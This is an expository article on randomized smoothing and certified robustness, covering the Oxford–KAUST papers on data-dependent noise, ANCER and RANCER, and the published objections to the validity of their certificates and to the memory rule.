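# Certified robustness and randomized smoothing research at Oxford's Torr Vision Group

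## Randomized smoothing and the group's work on it

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It produces robustness certificates, which guarantee that a model's output stays the same for every alteration of an input within a stated region. Since 2020 the Torr Vision Group, Philip Torr's computer vision and machine learning group at the University of Oxford, has published a series of papers on such certificates with researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Most of these papers start from a 2019 theorem about Gaussian noise and change the noise or adapt the guarantee to other kinds of alteration or output.

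### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input designed to make a model err. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see and still make the network mislabel the picture. The early defences were heuristic. The most successful, adversarial training, generates harmful perturbations during training and adds the altered images to the training set. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that testing such a defence can show only that one attack found no harmful perturbation, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust.

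A certificate covers every perturbation up to a given size, including those from attacks that nobody has yet devised. A certification method is sound if its certificates are never wrong, or are wrong only with a stated small probability, and complete if it certifies every robust input. Exact methods achieve both by solving a logical or optimisation problem over the whole network, but in 2019 none had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations (the network's intermediate values). Randomized smoothing gives up completeness and treats the network as a black box. At that time it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

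### The researchers and their papers

Adel Bibi completed his PhD at KAUST in 2020 under Bernard Ghanem, according to KAUST's profile *Adel Bibi*. The University of Oxford's profile, also titled *Adel Bibi*, says he joined Torr's group as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2020 and is now a Senior Researcher there. He still has ties to KAUST, which awarded a grant for a 36-month project with Ghanem on the safety of AI agents, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity*.

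The main papers are these, with publication years from ML Anthology's *Bibi, Adel*, a bibliography page, except for the first, which circulated before its publication in 2022:

- December 2020: Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, chose the noise level separately for each input.
- 2022: *DeformRS* certified classifiers against deformations of an image.
- 2022: *ANCER* replaced ball-shaped certified regions with ellipsoids and similar shapes.
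- 2023: *RANCER* allowed those shapes to tilt away from the pixel axes.
- 2023: *Certifying Ensembles* gave a theory for classifiers that combine several others.
- 2025: *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks* extended certificates to confidence scores.
- 2025: *Shh, Don't Say That!* extended them to the outputs of language models.

### The Gaussian certificate

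The method needs an ordinary neural network, the base classifier f, and a noise level σ, which is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. For an image x the procedure has three steps:

1. Make many noisy copies x + ε, adding to each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base classifier on every copy and record its label.
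3. Return the label that occurs most often.

These steps define a new classifier g, the smoothed classifier. (Alfarra and colleagues average the base classifier's class probabilities instead of counting its labels. The formula below is the same.)

Let c_A be the most common label, p_A the probability that f assigns it to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns c_A at x + δ for every perturbation δ shorter than

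R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. The length of δ is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.85) is about 1.04 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 covers changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps each.

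With two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of an image x and those of a perturbed image x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions largely coincide, and no base classifier can label them very differently. Cohen and colleagues made this exact by finding the worst case. Among all base classifiers that assign c_A with probability at least p_A around x, the one that assigns it least often around x + δ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability of c_A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The label stays the same as long as the first value is larger than the second, and solving that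 inequality for ‖δ‖ gives R.

The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, but it does require σ to be the same at x and at x + δ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) later challenged the group's data-dependent certificates on this point.

Earlier certificates for the same procedure, by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues and by Bai Li and colleagues, gave smaller radii. Certifying a radius larger than R requires knowing more about f than p_A and p_B, because for any perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed label changes. The true radius for a particular network may still be far larger than R. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g returns the same label everywhere, but the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

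### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. If the procedure used the raw frequency and this happened to exceed the true p_A, the radius would be too large and the certificate would be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound, which lies below the true p_A except with a small probability α, set to 0.001.

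Their procedure first labels 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how often the guessed class occurs and computes the bound from that count. Reusing the first 100 copies would bias the estimate upward, because the guessed class may have come first partly by chance. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound), and otherwise it abstains. For example, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are assigned to the guessed class, the bound is about 0.989. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.145, compared with 1.16 if the observed frequency of 0.99 were used instead of the bound.

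This short form of the radius treats all remaining probability as if it belonged to a single runner-up class, which Cohen and colleagues found to be roughly true in practice. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short form gives a smaller radius when that probability is spread over several classes. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, for example, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the short form certifies no radius at all. Such cases are more common under heavy noise, which spreads the predicted labels over more classes.

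The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound on p_A is 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. This limit rises very slowly with more samples, and a radius of 5σ would require about 24 million copies of one image.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is probabilistic. With α = 0.001, certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, could produce up to ten false certificates on average. The guarantee also applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses exact probabilities, whereas a working system must estimate them from samples. An attacker who moves an image by almost R can bring the top two labels close to a tie and make the sampled classifier abstain.

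Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness only to perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm. A slight rotation of a photograph can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, putting the rotated image outside the certified ball. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends guarantees for ℓp norms, which include ℓ2, as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses.

A more practical difficulty is that certificates do not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) stresses that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. If the image that arrives has a certified radius R, an attacker who moved it by less than R has not changed its label, but the certificate cannot show that the attacker moved it by less than R. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users who hear of "guaranteed" robustness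 may expect more security than this.

Alfarra and colleagues note that the formula for the certified radius holds whatever class g predicts, so a misclassified image can have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a radius of at least a given size. In the 2019 experiments, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 49%.

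Many papers also give the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. A gain in ACR alone is weak evidence of progress. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can reach an arbitrarily high ACR. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is right on a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set. Its radius on those images is the maximum, 3.8σ, so its ACR grows without limit as σ increases. They also found that training methods that improved ACR consistently reduced robustness on hard inputs.

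### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that, at that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Certification is still slow on newer hardware. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 samples. They also measured up to 691 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer.

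Adaptive methods stop sampling early on easy images, but in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests they still used about 5,900 to 7,300 passes through the network per image, compared with a fixed 10,000 without early stopping. The faster alternatives weaken the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the sampling result in a single pass. Its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained by sampling, in a comparison that allowed each method a failure probability of 25%.

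Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, consider even 2,000 passes per input often too much computation for deployment. Their alternative needs one pass for the certificate and 50 for the label. It bounds the average rate of false approvals over future inputs, at 5% in their ImageNet test, but guarantees nothing about any particular input. It certified 56% of images at radius 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

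Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with an approximate formula and report 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. For networks trained without noisy images, direct sampling at σ = 0.5 certified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius zero, while the formula certified 85.4%. This gap makes it very unlikely that the formula describes the smoothed classifier to which the 2019 theorem applies. In the same experiments, training with noise raised the figure for direct sampling to 63.4%, which shows how much ordinary smoothing depends on such training.

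### The choice of noise level

For a fixed p_A, the radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also obscures the image and lowers p_A. The image with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 has a radius of about 1.16. If doubling σ to 1.0 lowers p_A to 0.85, the radius falls to 1.0 × 1.04, or about 1.04. Doubling σ increases the radius only if p_A stays above about 0.88.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains the same effect geometrically. Once the noise is wide compared with the region of inputs that f assigns to a class, most noisy copies of an input land outside that region, and the certified radius shrinks to zero. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius rose with σ up to a point between 0.50 and 1.00, then declined.

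Too little noise fails for a different reason. At σ = 0.25 the sampling ceiling of 3.8σ is about 0.95, so no image at all can receive a certificate of radius 1. Both effects appear in the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
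| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

No single noise level works well for both small and large radii. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 gives a certified accuracy of 22% at radius 1 but lowers ordinary accuracy by 30 percentage points. A fixed σ applies the same tradeoff to every image, although an image far from the decision boundary could tolerate more noise and one close to it may already be misclassified. Alfarra and colleagues concluded that σ should vary with the input.

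## Fitting the noise to each input

Alfarra and colleagues keep the trained network as it is and choose σ separately for each image x, so that the certified radius becomes as large as possible. Both p_A and p_B depend on how much noise the copies contain, so they write the radius as a function of σ:

R(σ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A(σ)) − Φ⁻¹(p_B(σ))).

The σ that gives the largest certified radius differs between images. In one example, the best σ found was 0.368, compared with a fixed value of 0.5. In another, it was 0.423, compared with 0.25.

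### The search for σ

The search uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves σ a small step in the direction that increases R:

1. Set σ to the value used when training the network.
2. Draw noise, run the base classifier on the noisy copies and average its class probabilities.
3. Take the highest and second-highest averages as estimates of p_A and p_B, and compute R.
4. Compute the derivative of R with respect to σ, multiply it by a step size of 0.0001 and add the result to σ.
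5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a preset number of times, K.

Most of the experiments use only one noisy copy per step. After the last step, the usual procedure certifies the image at the final σ with 100,000 fresh copies, so the certificate does not use the rough estimates from the search. The search gives neighbouring inputs different values of σ, which the 2019 theorem does not allow, so Alfarra and colleagues add a memory rule that forces later predictions to agree with earlier certified regions.

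Step 4 needs care because changing σ changes the distribution of the noise. The direct way to estimate the derivative is to weight each copy's output by how much more or less likely its noise becomes as σ grows. For an input with d values, that weight is (‖ε̂‖² − d)/σ, where ε̂ is the noise divided by σ, and its typical size is √(2d)/σ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at σ = 0.5 the weights are around ±157, and their random variation obscures the small effect of σ on the output.

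Alfarra and colleagues avoid these weights with the reparameterization trick. They draw ε̂ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and write the noisy copy as x + σε̂. The distribution of ε̂ does not depend on σ, so changing σ only rescales each noise sample. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, can then compute how the output changes with σ.

A simpler alternative is to try many values of σ and keep the best. Alfarra and colleagues tested this with the same limit of 200 network evaluations per image, and it did worse than even a fixed σ. With so few noisy copies at each value, the value that scores best often does so by chance.

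### Fitting the noise during training

The same search can run during training. For each batch of images, it updates every image's σ, starting from the value found in the previous pass through the data. An existing training method then uses those values in place of its single σ.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain Gaussian noise, Alfarra and colleagues used a fixed σ for 50 passes over the training data, then fitted it with one search step per pass for the remaining 150. For ImageNet, they trained published networks for another 30 passes.

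### Gains in certified accuracy

The experiments cover three ways of training the base classifier. The method of Cohen and colleagues adds Gaussian noise to the training images. SmoothAdv trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a penalty for small certified radii. The networks were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, two sizes of a common image classifier. This table gives the certified accuracies that Alfarra and colleagues report at radius 0.5:

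| Dataset and training method | Fixed σ | σ fitted at certification only | σ fitted in training and certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | 40.1% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 46.7% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 43.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet, Cohen | 49.0% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 54.6% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from fitting σ to each input at certification, which requires no retraining. On ImageNet, retraining the Cohen network roughly doubles the gain.

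In the abstract of the published version, Alfarra and colleagues claim larger gains of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet over the strongest baseline at radius 0.5. That baseline, SmoothAdv, gains only 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. The preprint and the conference version have the same tables.

The abstract's figures match the gains in certified accuracy at radius 0.25, where MACER rises from 59.3% to 68.3% on CIFAR-10 and the Cohen network rises from 58.2% to 64.2% on ImageNet. But SmoothAdv with fixed noise is a stronger CIFAR-10 baseline at that radius, reaching 62.4%, which reduces the gain to 5.9 points.

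The full tables run from radius 0 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and to 4 on ImageNet. For each radius, Alfarra and colleagues report the best result over three training values of σ and, with fitted noise, over values of K as well. No single classifier achieves a whole row, because the figure at radius 0.25 may come from one network and the figure at radius 1.5 from another, whereas a user has to choose one network for all inputs. The choice of K also gives the fitted version more settings to pick from than the baseline has.

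The CIFAR-10 baselines stop at σ = 0.5, so the sampling ceiling of 3.8σ prevents them from certifying any radius above 1.9. Fitting σ raises that ceiling for some images, but a larger fixed σ also raises it. In the 2019 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, a network trained at σ = 1.00 certified 14% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.5. The best result with fitted noise is 8.8%, using the same training method but a different network.

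The search also works for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. Here the noise is uniform between −λ and λ, and the certified radius is λ(p_A − p_B). Fitting λ to each image raised certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius 0.5 from 75% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 70% on ImageNet.

The extra computing time is modest. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.6 seconds with fixed noise and 1.8 seconds on average with 900 search steps. Certifying an ImageNet image took 109.5 seconds with fixed noise and 136 seconds with 400 steps, about a quarter longer.

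### What the average certified radius adds

Fitting σ also raised the average certified radius (ACR). For SmoothAdv, with σ fitted in training as well, ACR rose from 0.681 to 0.812 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.287 to 1.514 on ImageNet. However, ACR gives far more weight to gains on easy images than to gains on hard ones.

Sun and colleagues calculated the size of this bias. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds the same amount to the average radius. They then trained networks to exploit the bias by discarding hard images and showing easy ones more often, and reached the highest ACR then reported on CIFAR-10.

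The number of noisy copies can also change which of two classifiers has the higher ACR. Sun and colleagues use a balanced two-class test set to compare a classifier that always gives the same label with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every image. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 or 200 copies, but the lower with 100. They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set instead of ACR.

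Sun and colleagues studied smoothing with a fixed σ, but fitting the noise to each input can add to the bias in another way. If every noisy copy of an easy image gets the same label both before and after σ is raised by 0.1, the image's certified radius grows by 0.38. The distribution of p_A would not show this increase, because the same p_A gives different radii at different noise levels. A fair comparison of data-dependent methods therefore needs certified accuracy at several radii.

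One of the reported ACR values also conflicts with the certified accuracies beside it. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For the Cohen network on CIFAR-10 with σ fitted at certification only, the accuracies in the table limit that area to about 0.72, but the reported ACR is 0.784. This may be because the ACR combines the best setting for each image, in which case it does not describe any single classifier.

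### Objections to the search

In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) dispute the validity of the resulting certificates and also criticise the search. They first object that using one noisy copy per step makes the gradient extremely noisy.

With a single copy, the algorithm can also miss disagreement between copies, because it picks the top class again at each step. Suppose the network labels half the noisy copies "cat" and half "dog", each with 99% confidence. Averaged over many copies, p_A and p_B are both about one half and the radius is zero. But an estimate from any one copy gives a p_A of 0.99 and a large radius, so the search increases σ. The MACER experiments used eight copies per step, which makes this error less likely.

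The second complaint is about a line of code that limits the estimated probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98. Without some limit, a probability of 1 would produce an infinite radius. With these limits, the estimated radius is 2.05σ whenever the top probability is above 0.98 and the runner-up is below 0.02. The search then raises σ at a constant rate until either probability moves back inside the limits. The later certification allows a radius of up to 3.8σ, so a smaller σ might have worked almost as well.

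For example, if a flat boundary at distance 1 from the image separates two classes, the certification procedure typically certifies a radius of about 0.93 at σ = 0.26. The limited estimate keeps rising until σ reaches about 0.49, where the certified radius is still only about 0.99. The extra noise does no harm with a flat boundary, but in a real network it can shrink the radius or change the label.

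The third complaint is that R(σ) often has no maximum. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns one class inside a ball of radius 1 and another class everywhere outside. The image to certify lies at the centre. In two dimensions, the formula gives these values:

| σ | Label of the smoothed classifier | R(σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | inside class (correct) | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | inside class (correct) | 0.55 |
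| 2 | outside class (wrong) | 2.4 |
| 5 | outside class (wrong) | 10.3 |

If the search starts above σ = 0.85, where the label changes, σ keeps growing, and so does the radius for the wrong class. The same happens for most classifiers in an unbounded input space, because one class usually dominates far from the image. Only the step size and K then limit σ. If the search starts below 0.85, it moves towards smaller σ, so the result also depends heavily on the starting value.

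Alfarra and colleagues define their objective with the class fixed at the one predicted under the starting σ, and point out that an exact solution could then never give a smaller radius than the starting σ. Their algorithm does not hold the class fixed, and its results sometimes fall below the baseline. On CIFAR-10, fitting σ at certification lowered the Cohen network's accuracy at radius 0 from 79.9% to 77.2%.

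The search raised certified accuracy at most radii for all three training methods, and more search steps raised it further, especially at large radii. The search therefore finds useful noise levels on average, but it does not reliably find the best one for a given image.

### ANCER: one noise level per pixel value

A certified ball can extend only as far as the nearest point on the decision boundary, even if the boundary is much farther away in every other direction. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ball with an ellipsoid. It gives each of the n values in an image its own noise level σ_i, so the certified region can extend farther along some values than others.

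The proof uses Lipschitz functions. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance D changes the output by at most L × D. If a classifier's score for every class is L-Lipschitz, a perturbation δ of length ‖δ‖ can lower the top score by at most L‖δ‖ and raise any other score by at most the same amount. The label therefore cannot change while ‖δ‖ is less than the gap between the top two scores divided by 2L.

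For an ordinary network, a useful value of L is hard to obtain. Smoothing supplies one. If Φ⁻¹ converts each smoothed class probability into a score, that score is 1-Lipschitz, provided that each component of δ is measured in units of its own noise level. The certificate therefore covers every δ for which

√(Σ δ_i²/σ_i²) ≤ r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This region is an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths rσ_i. If all the σ_i are equal, it is the ball from the 2019 theorem.

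Eiras and colleagues compare ellipsoids by volume. Their proxy radius, r(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_n)^(1/n), is r multiplied by the geometric mean of the noise levels, and a ball with that radius has the same volume as the ellipsoid. In two dimensions, noise levels of 0.2 and 0.8 with r = 2 give half-axes of 0.4 and 1.6 and a proxy radius of 2 × √0.16, or 0.8. But the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid has a radius of only 0.4, so an attacker who can choose any direction might need to move the input only slightly farther than that.

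In high dimensions, volume is an even weaker indicator of robustness in the worst direction. If one of the 3,072 noise levels for a CIFAR-10 image shrinks tenfold while r stays the same, the proxy radius falls by less than 0.1%, but the radius of the inscribed ball can shrink tenfold.

The optimisation therefore maximises the proxy radius while requiring the shortest half-axis to be at least as long as the radius found by the single-σ search. If that search had certified a ball of radius 0.5, the constraint would rule out the ellipse in the example. This exact problem is hard to solve, so Eiras and colleagues relax it by adding a reward for a long shortest half-axis and keeping every σ_i at or above the single fitted σ. This doesn't guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the ball, because more noise can reduce r.

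The search starts from the single fitted σ and takes 100 further steps, with 100 noisy copies per step. It limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, a wider range than in the earlier code. For networks trained with plain Gaussian noise, the results were:

| Dataset and noise | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ACR | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed σ | 51% | 0.722 | 0.722 |
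| CIFAR-10, one fitted σ per image | 62% | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 77% | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet, fixed σ | 56% | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| ImageNet, one fitted σ per image | 59% | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| ImageNet, ANCER | 70% | 1.810 | 1.981 |

The certified accuracy and ACR for ANCER count only the ball inside each ellipsoid, so greater volume alone does not explain the gains in these metrics. The gains may come partly from the longer search with more copies, since the comparison changes both the search and the shape of the noise. Certification took 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 147 seconds per ImageNet image.

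The gains were less consistent for MACER on CIFAR-10. At radius 1, ANCER certified 34% of images, compared with 40% for a single fitted σ and 37% for fixed noise. For ℓ1 certificates on ImageNet, ANCER raised the average proxy radius from 0.729 to 1.513 but left the ordinary ACR almost unchanged at 0.730, so the extra volume gave almost no protection against an attacker who can choose the worst direction.

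The baselines in these experiments are also much stronger than those of Alfarra and colleagues. MACER with fixed noise certifies 59% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 43.6% in the earlier paper, where the best result with fitted noise is 52.8%. Differences between trained networks can therefore exceed the gain from fitting σ, so the gain can be measured only by comparing results on the same network.

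### RANCER: rotated ellipsoids

ANCER can stretch its ellipsoids only along individual pixel values, but a safe direction may involve many pixels at once. In *RANCER*, Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues rotate the axes to fit each image. Searching over all rotations would take too much computation, so they compute the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the network's loss curves around the image. They use its eigenvectors, the principal directions of that curvature, as the new axes, then fit one noise level to each axis, as in ANCER.

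In tests on CIFAR-10, rotation raised certified accuracy from 75% to 81% at radius 0.25 and from 43% to 48% at radius 0.5. It also increased the time per image from 7.65 to 19.1 seconds. Each image needs its own rotation matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, and the memory rule requires storing it.

The absolute figures are well below those in the ANCER paper, where ANCER certified up to 77% at radius 0.5. In the same tests, a single fitted σ certified only 38% of images at radius 0.25, compared with 56% for fixed noise. Alfarra and colleagues found the opposite, which further suggests that the single-σ search depends on the network and its settings.

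## Whether the data-dependent certificates are valid

The 2019 theorem requires a single σ, but data-dependent smoothing searches for a new σ for every input, including altered ones. Suppose the search returns σ = 0.5 for a clean image and the procedure certifies a radius of 1.16. The theorem then guarantees that the classifier smoothed at σ = 0.5 gives the same label everywhere within that distance of the image. But if an attacker submits an altered image, the search may return σ = 0.3, and the guarantee does not cover the label predicted at that σ.

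Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a later version of their paper and add the memory rule to close it. Súkeník and colleagues argue that the original certificates are invalid and that the memory rule leaves most of the problem unsolved.

### A counterexample in two dimensions

Súkeník and colleagues reuse the classifier from their criticism of the search, which outputs class 1 within distance 1 of the origin and class 0 everywhere else. A search that follows the exact radius formula treats two points very differently:

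1. At the point [50, 0], almost all noisy copies land outside the disc, so the label is class 0. The radius keeps growing with σ, so the search raises σ for as long as it runs. At σ = 15, the certified radius is about 57.
2. At the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 lowers σ, so the label stays class 1.

The certificate at [50, 0] is false because the origin is 50 away, inside the certified ball, and has a different label.

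Súkeník and colleagues concede that the example is a bit "extreme". With 100,000 noisy copies, a radius above 50 requires σ to exceed about 13. At the published step size, the search would take more than 60,000 steps to reach that σ, compared with 900 in the CIFAR-10 timing tests. But for a certificate to be false, only one input inside the certified ball needs a σ different enough to change its label.

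### The effect of dimension

How much σ may differ depends on the number of values in the input. In high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise is almost constant for a given σ. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9. A base classifier could assign different labels to points at those two distances from the image. Its smoothed label would then change with σ even if the image stayed the same.

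Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Let σ₀ be the noise level at the certified input, σ₁ a smaller noise level at another input, and N the number of values. If p_A is the only known fact about the base classifier, no certificate can cover the second input when

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/N.

A similar condition applies when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the formula allows. MNIST is a dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

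| Dataset | Values per image | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999 and σ = 0.5, the usual formula gives a radius of about 1.55. To certify even a radius of 1, every image within that distance must have a σ of at least about 0.477, which is 4.7% lower. On ImageNet, the same p_A allows a drop of only 0.6%. These limits are necessary but not sufficient, because they apply even when the two inputs coincide. When the inputs differ, their noise levels must be closer still.

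This result concerns the worst base classifier with a given p_A, so it does not show that any particular trained network changes its label inside a stated radius. For trained networks, Súkeník and colleagues argue that the search is unstable, and they find it "hard to believe" that the search would keep σ nearly constant across a certified ball.

They also built a sound alternative in which σ changes slowly by design. σ is larger for images far from their nearest neighbours in the training set, and its logarithm differs between any two images by at most r times the distance between them. At r = 0.01, σ can change by only about 1% per unit of distance. The certified radius ends at the first distance where the largest possible increase or decrease in σ could change the label.

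On CIFAR-10, this method did better than fixed noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally worse at σ = 0.5. It did not significantly change ordinary accuracy. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

### The memory rule

The rule of Alfarra and colleagues places no limit on how fast σ changes. Instead, the system stores every input with its label and certified ball. For each new input, it runs the search and the sampling procedure as before, then compares the result with every stored ball:

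- If the two labels are the same, the new input keeps its label and ball, even if the balls overlap.
- If the labels differ and the new input lies inside the stored ball, it takes the stored label. Its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If the labels differ and the new input lies outside the stored ball but the balls overlap, it keeps its label. Its ball shrinks until the two no longer overlap.

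For example, suppose a stored ball has a radius of 1, and a new input has a different label and a radius of 0.8. If the new input is 0.4 away from the stored one, it takes the stored label and a radius of 0.6. If it is 1.5 away, it keeps its own label and its radius falls to 0.5.

As long as the system keeps its memory, the rule alone ensures that no later prediction can contradict an earlier certificate, whatever the network would have predicted.

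Eiras and colleagues adapted the rule for ANCER's ellipsoids. Finding the largest ellipsoid that fits inside another is difficult, so ANCER abstains when a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label. For inputs outside the stored region, it first checks whether the balls enclosing the two ellipsoids overlap, and runs a slower exact test only if they do. If the ellipsoids themselves overlap, ANCER replaces the new one with a ball small enough to avoid the stored region.

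### How the order of inputs changes the result

Suppose a clean photograph of a cat and an altered copy are 0.3 apart. When each is considered separately, the clean image gets the label "cat" with a radius of 0.6, and the altered copy gets "dog" with a radius of 0.5.

If the clean image arrives first, the system stores a "cat" ball of radius 0.6. The altered copy falls inside that ball, so the system labels it "cat" with a radius of 0.3, and the attack fails.

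If the altered copy arrives first, the system stores a "dog" ball of radius 0.5. The clean image falls inside that ball, so the system labels it "dog" with a certified radius of 0.2. The attacker has caused an error on an image that the network would have classified correctly, and the same error affects every later image within 0.5 of the altered copy.

In many attacks, the system never receives the clean image. The memory then contains nothing near the altered copy, so the rule cannot correct the copy's label. With a fixed σ, a certificate at the altered copy also covers a clean image within the certified radius, whereas under the memory rule the clean image would receive the same label only because the altered copy came first.

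### Objections and the authors' replies

Súkeník and colleagues object that this dependence on order makes new attacks possible. They argue that a fair comparison would use the worst certified accuracy over all orders of the test set. Alfarra and colleagues concede that the order matters in principle, but they found no overlapping balls with different labels in their experiments, so the order did not affect their results. Eiras and colleagues report few intersections and count each one as an abstention in ANCER's results.

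The second objection is that the memory required grows with every input. At four bytes per value, a million ImageNet images of 150,528 values each would need about 600 gigabytes. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that memory use and the number of comparisons both grow in proportion to the number of stored inputs, and they leave a more practical solution to future work.

Eiras and colleagues add that every prediction now requires the full certification procedure, whereas ordinary smoothing can predict a label from far fewer noisy copies. They suggest using the method offline, clearing the memory whenever the model is updated, and speeding up comparisons with k-d trees, a data structure for finding nearby points. However, k-d trees lose most of their advantage in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

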